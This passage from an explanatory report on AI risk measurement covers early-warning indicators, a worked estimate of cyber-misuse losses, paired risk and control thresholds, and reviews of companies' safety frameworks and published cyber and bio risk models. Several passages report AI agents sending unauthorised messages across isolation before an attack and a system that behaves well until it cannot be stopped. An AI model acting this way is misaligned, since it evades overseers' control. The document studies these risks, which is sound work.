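Level 4 includes measurable harm and Level 5 describes the disaster itself, so the useful warnings are at the lower levels. The institute thinks that loss of control is most likely to emerge gradually, which would leave some time at each level to prepare for the next. But a very capable system that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped might go straight from Level 1 to Level 5. In the Hugging Face case, about two months passed between the agents' first unauthorised messages and the attack.

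### When there are no past cases

An alarm's accuracy is normally estimated from its record, but even a decent record leaves a lot of doubt. If an indicator had moved before eight of ten past disasters, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%, at 95% confidence. For a kind of disaster that has never occurred, there is no record, so any figure, such as the 80% in the example above, is a guess. There are several partial substitutes for a record.

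One way to decide whether a measure gives early warning is to check each link in the causal chain separately. Researchers can test whether a model finds software flaws, whether its attacks work on protected systems and whether defenders notice them, without waiting for all three to happen in a real disaster. But if a chain has four links and each has an independent 90% chance of being right, the whole chain has only a 66% chance. Researchers also can't check a link that everyone forgot to include. Ziosi and colleagues observe that rapid change has left research on advanced AI without a stable scientific consensus, so a chain that most experts accept this year may look naive in two years.

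A company can also test a measure against smaller events of the same kind. If it suspects that unauthorised messages between agents come before escapes, it can check whether messages increased before its last 20 minor escapes, and whether they also increased in weeks without an escape. The second comparison is easy to forget, but it gives the false-alarm rate. This method assumes that a catastrophe would begin the same way as a minor escape. The mining data are a reason for caution, because most near misses there had different causes from most deaths.

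Companies can also stage the event by instructing an agent to misbehave inside a sealed copy of their network. They can then measure how soon each indicator changes and how much time is left before the agent reaches something valuable. This is the only substitute that directly measures lead time, though it shares the limits of other staged tests.

People who believe in an indicator can publish predictions and let others score them. A safety team might predict that once any model scores above 60% on a certain hacking test, companies will report at least five AI-discovered flaws in widely used software within six months. If three such predictions in a row come true, the indicator deserves more trust. If the flaws never appear, the team should doubt its theory, and it will have learned this well before a catastrophe is at stake. These predictions would test only the early part of the chain,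 and few developers have published any so far.

An indicator without a long record is still less trustworthy than one that has it. IChemE, the professional body for chemical engineers, warns that even leading measures in its own industry do not predict the future. But a lack of statistics isn't always a good reason to wait. At Texas City, people could tell that overfilling a tower with fuel was dangerous without a study of past explosions, and the tower's gauges had repeatedly gone out of range.

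Some warnings are single events that never form a trend. Before a gas plant at Longford in Australia exploded in 1998, it had an unusual incident with very low temperatures, which Hopkins thinks managers should have treated as a warning. A company that watches only its charts will miss an event like this. When OpenAI's isolated agents began leaving each other messages in May 2026, there was no historical rate to compare the messages with, but any engineer could have explained why the agents should not have been able to leave them.

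## Combining the three kinds of evidence in one decision

After a warning, somebody has to decide whether to release a model, restrict it or pay for better controls. The decision depends on the size of the risk, which nobody can work out from harm records, hazard analyses or capability tests alone.

### A worked estimate

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000 attacks a year on a country's companies, that 2% succeed, and that each success costs the victim $5 million. Without AI, companies lose $100 million a year to 20 successful attacks. A developer wants to release a model that would raise the success rate to 4% if criminals could use it freely. The developer's filters and account checks stop 90% of that help. The added loss is

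1,000 × (4% − 2%) × (1 − 90%) × $5 million = $10 million a year

and comes from two extra successful attacks. The last two columns show how the result changes when one input varies and the others stay fixed.

| Input | Value | Framing that supplies it | Plausible range | Added loss a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 1,000 | Harm: police, insurers' and victims' records | 700 to 1,500 | $7 million to $15 million |
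| Success rate without AI | 2% | Harm: the same records | Held fixed | – |
| Cost of a successful attack | $5 million | Harm: insurance claims, impact studies | $2 million to $12 million | $4 million to $24 million |
| Increase in success rate from AI | 2 percentage points | Capability: tests of the model, trials with and without it | 1 to 4 points | $5 million to $20 million |
| Share of the help that gets past the controls | 10% | Hazard: analysis and staged attacks on the controls | 2% to 50% | $2 million to $50 million |

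Each kind of evidence has gaps. Harm records often miss failed attacks, which victims may never notice. If researchers know of 20 successful attacks but not the number of attempts, they can estimate how much AI would multiply the successes. If AI would double them, adding 20, and 90% of that help is blocked, the result is again two extra successful attacks. Capability tests show what a model can do in a laboratory, so somebody still has to judge how much a model with a given score would help real criminals.

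The formula also leaves out any effect AI might have on the number of attacks. If the model led criminals to make 500 more attempts despite the controls, and still only the usual 2% succeeded, there would be ten more successful attacks, costing $50 million, or five times the original estimate.

### Which uncertainty dominates

In this example, the controls matter most. If they stop 80% of the help instead of 90%, twice as much gets through and the added loss doubles. The range for the controls is also wide because staged attacks include only the tricks that testers know.

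Combining all the low values gives about $0.3 million, and combining all the high values gives $360 million. Neither extreme is likely, so analysts use *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer repeatedly draws a random value for each input and records the result. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the inputs are independent, and each range extends further above its middle value than below it. About 90% of the results then fall between $1.4 million and $75 million.

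Their average is about $20 million, twice the original estimate, because the high results exceed $10 million by more than the low ones fall short of it. Someone who multiplies the middle values of the inputs can therefore underestimate the average loss considerably.

The simulation also shows that the developer should spend its next research money on testing the controls, even if its staff would find it easier to run another hacking test on the model. If the developer established that exactly 10% of the help gets through, the range would narrow to roughly $3 million to $33 million. Learning the exact number of attacks would barely change it.

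### Pairing risk indicators with control indicators

The same calculation can run backwards, from an acceptable loss to the controls a model needs. In their risk management framework, Campos and colleagues start with a *risk tolerance*, their term for a risk threshold, and translate it into pairs of limits. One limit in each pair applies to a key risk indicator, usually a test score, and the other to a key control indicator. When a model reaches the first limit, its controls must meet the second.

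If the tolerance in the example is $10 million a year, the pairs are:

| Success rate that AI would allow without controls | Share of the help that controls must stop |
|---|---|
| 3% | 80% |
| 4% | 90% |
| 6% | 95% |
| 12% | 98% |

In practice, the left-hand column would contain test scores, once experts had judged what success rate each score corresponds to. Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a hacking test, needs a specified level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. They acknowledge that current methods can't establish such links well.

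Any two of the three quantities determine the third. If the best controls available stop 95% of the help, the developer has to keep the success rate at or below 6% or accept a higher loss. Campos and colleagues say that developers have few effective controls for the most serious AI risks, so capability is the main thing they can adjust. If a developer can't reach the required control level, it should pause development until it can.

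The required level can also rise when the model hasn't changed. If criminals double their attacks to 2,000 a year, a model at 4% needs controls that stop 95% of the help instead of 90%. A developer therefore has to follow crime trends as well as its own test results.

Someone also has to decide how much risk to tolerate. In aviation, the US regulator permits less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the limit for AI too, and developers to publish their own until regulators do. That seems right, because most of the people who would bear the losses have no say in a developer's decisions.

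### How far companies have got

Few companies have published anything close to such a table. For *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them and governing the process. Scores range from 0% for a criterion the company doesn't mention to 100% for an exemplary answer. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

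Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best answer to every criterion would score 54% overall, but only 39% on risk analysis, the area that includes tolerances and paired limits.

No company stated its risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm in deaths and dollars but gives no acceptable probability. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for numerical thresholds for risk indicators. None scored above 10% for numerical thresholds for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to bypass the filters. Outsiders therefore can't calculate whether a company's safeguards are strong enough for its models, even if the company publishes every test score.

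The ranking deserves less weight than these gaps. SaferAI took its criteria from a framework by Campos and colleagues, who also worked at SaferAI, so a low score partly reflects a different view of how to manage risk. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, the AI company in the United Arab Emirates that ranked third. AI Lab Watch, another assessor, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, while SaferAI gave them 21% and 20%. SaferAI scored only the published frameworks, whereas other assessors also consider evidence such as safety research.

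A high score also doesn't show that a company keeps its promises or sets its limits at sensible levels. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. Anthropic's score is out of date because it applies to a policy the company replaced in February 2026.

### Published models of cyber risk

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They estimate the risk from each kind by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They calculate the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of the steps an attack needs, such as getting into a network and moving through it.

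Nobody has measured how a test score changes these quantities, so the team asked experts. It approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert considered hypothetical AI models that could solve progressively harder test tasks. At each level of difficulty, the experts gave the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess and their confidence in the range. They then discussed their reasons and answered again.

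A single scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different backgrounds. Both the human and simulated experts gave estimates for the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' estimate.

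Murray and colleagues found the AI of late 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the fall may come from the method. The simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than those in the original data, which removes the rare high values that raise an average.

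All four inputs contributed about equally to the uncertainty, unlike in the worked example, where one input dominated. The team left out safeguards, assuming that attackers could use everything a model can do. The same assumption would raise the loss in the worked example from $10 million to $100 million. The team advises against using its exact figures for decisions, which is sensible given how much the human and simulated experts disagreed.

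*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) adds a factor for who can use a model. It starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year (range $100 billion to $1 trillion). By its calculation, public access to a model as skilled as Claude Mythos Preview would add $67.9 billion a year. To lower that added cost to $1 billion, access restrictions would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5% of the public level.

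About 73% of the added loss comes from low-skill attacks such as phishing. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this share is an assumption about how to divide the $500 billion, so it is not evidence that low-skill attacks matter most. They also count no benefit from using AI in defence. If AI defences prevented three quarters of the added loss from low-skill attacks, the total added loss would fall to $30.7 billion.

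### A published model of biological risk

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the chance that an individual or a very small group deliberately causes an epidemic. The model has six inputs: how many people have various levels of training, how many of them could make a virus, how many could avoid being stopped, how many would try, how often an attack would become an epidemic, and how many people would die. The numbers come from past attacks, comparisons with similar events, interviews and a forecasting survey.

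Suppose AI raised the share of science graduates able to make an influenza virus from 1% to 11%, and also helped them plan an attack. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such an attack would rise from 0.15% to about 1% before any new safeguards, with a 90% range of 0.15% to 13%. Among those who reviewed the work, the median estimate was 0.1% for the six experts and 0.6% for the five superforecasters.

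In this scenario, the number of people with the ability would rise elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because most of the people gaining it belong to groups that Righetti considers less likely to attempt an attack than people with doctorates in laboratory biology. Much of the uncertainty comes from two quantities that can't be learned by testing a model: how many of those biologists would want to attempt an attack and how deadly the worst epidemics would be.

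It also matters whether this estimate is a median or a mean. Righetti reports 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI assistance, which appears to be the median of the simulations. Multiplying the central figures, a 0.15% chance and 2.5 million deaths, gives 3,750. With AI assistance, the same calculation gives about 26,000 instead of the reported 14,000. A government comparing the risk with the cost of safeguards needs the mean, because rare, very deadly epidemics account for much of the expected loss.

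Anterola and colleagues considered the biological evidence too thin to justify a number. Their caution is appropriate for a limit that regulators might one day enforce. But the wide range is more useful than no figure for deciding whether safeguards are worth paying for, since even its lower end implies a risk that most governments would take seriously.

### How combinations go wrong

A common mistake is to treat the best-measured quantity as the whole risk. Suppose a new model in the worked example raises the success rate to 5% instead of 4%, while a new trick for getting around the controls cuts the share of help they stop from 90% to 70%. A company that tracks only ability will report that the risk rose 50%, from $10 million to $15 million, when it actually rose to $45 million.

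A reader can spot this mistake by checking whether each number measures what it is used for. In the study by Murray and colleagues, phishing shows the largest increase from AI at late-2025 ability, but neither of the two hacking tests behind the estimates measures the ability to deceive people, which the team lists as a limitation. The finding may well be true, but it depends much more on the simulated experts' judgement than on test results.

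Companies can also rewrite a threshold once a model reaches it. xAI's draft framework set specific capability limits, but the final version, published in August 2025, did not. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Grok 4, released a month earlier, had scored above the draft's hacking limits. Google DeepMind once gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace of progress as an example of what would cross its threshold for automated AI research. It later changed this to a substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is much harder to check.

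Paired limits show the effect of such a change. If the developer in the worked example raises its limit from 4% to 6% without improving its controls, the added loss it accepts doubles to $20 million, whatever reason it gives for the change.

A missing threshold has a similar effect. Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards. Mythos Preview, the stronger model, triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy because the policy had no threshold for hacking. An earlier version had put off setting one, and the version published in February 2026 dropped hacking as a category.

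The absence of past harm is weak evidence against a risk that was unlikely to have caused harm yet, though people sometimes cite it to dismiss such risks. Ten years without a deliberate epidemic would be about 90% likely if the yearly chance were 1%, and 98.5% likely if it were 0.15%, so a decade without one barely helps to choose between the two estimates.

The opposite mistake is to use low capability scores to dismiss harm from weak systems. If a simple chatbot raises the success rate of phishing messages from 1% to 1.1% and criminals send a million messages, it adds 1,000 successes. At $10,000 each, that is $10 million in losses, as much as the advanced model in the worked example. Yet the chatbot would look harmless on a hacking test. A sign of this mistake is a risk report that discusses only what a model can't do and has no data on the people who use it or are affected by it.

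### False precision and hidden assumptions

Critics object, with good evidence, that multiplying guesses produces a number that looks more reliable than it is. One of the nine experts in the ransomware study gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI starting value, apparently without noticing. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. A figure such as $67.9 billion also looks accurate to within a few hundred million dollars, when the estimate of total cybercrime behind it could be wrong by hundreds of billions. Few readers who see such a figure in a headline will learn its range.

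Supporters reply that a decision made without numbers rests on the same assumptions but leaves them unstated. Campos and colleagues point out that companies with no stated risk tolerance still set one when they choose their safeguards. If the developer in the worked example calls its filters "sufficient" and releases the model, it has accepted an added loss of about $10 million a year, whether or not anyone calculated it. If the numbers are written down, an insurer who knows that attacks cost $12 million can correct the estimate.

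The reply is a good argument for publishing the inputs, but it doesn't show that the final number is accurate enough to base a decision on. That depends on how the range of results compares with the tolerance. In the worked example, about 90% of the results fell between $1.4 million and $75 million. If the tolerance is $100 million, the developer can go ahead despite the uncertainty. If it is $1 million, the developer clearly needs better controls. If it is $10 million, the estimate is too uncertain to decide by, and the developer should test its controls further before release.

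Anterola and colleagues treat their results in much the same way. Even if cybercrime costs only $100 billion a year, the added loss they estimate from public access would be about $13.6 billion, far above their $1 billion reference point. They are confident in that conclusion but not in their conclusion about restricted access, which changes with the assumptions. Their confidence may be too high, because this check varies only the total cost of cybercrime and not their guesses about how much AI helps attackers.

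### A checklist for judging a risk report

- Have the authors named the harm, the people affected and the period, and said how much risk they would accept?
- Can you find a number or a range for attempts, success without AI, the increase from AI, control failures and the cost of each success?
- Which of those numbers did somebody measure, which did somebody guess, and how far apart were the guesses?
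- Did testers try hard to bring out the model's full ability, and did outsiders choose the attacks on its controls?
- Which input could change the decision, and has anyone checked it for the current model?
- If the authors cite a lack of incidents, how likely would that be if the risk were real?
- Have the thresholds changed since the last report, and would the model have crossed the old ones?
- Did the authors look for harms that need little capability?
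- Who has to stop the release if the controls fall short?
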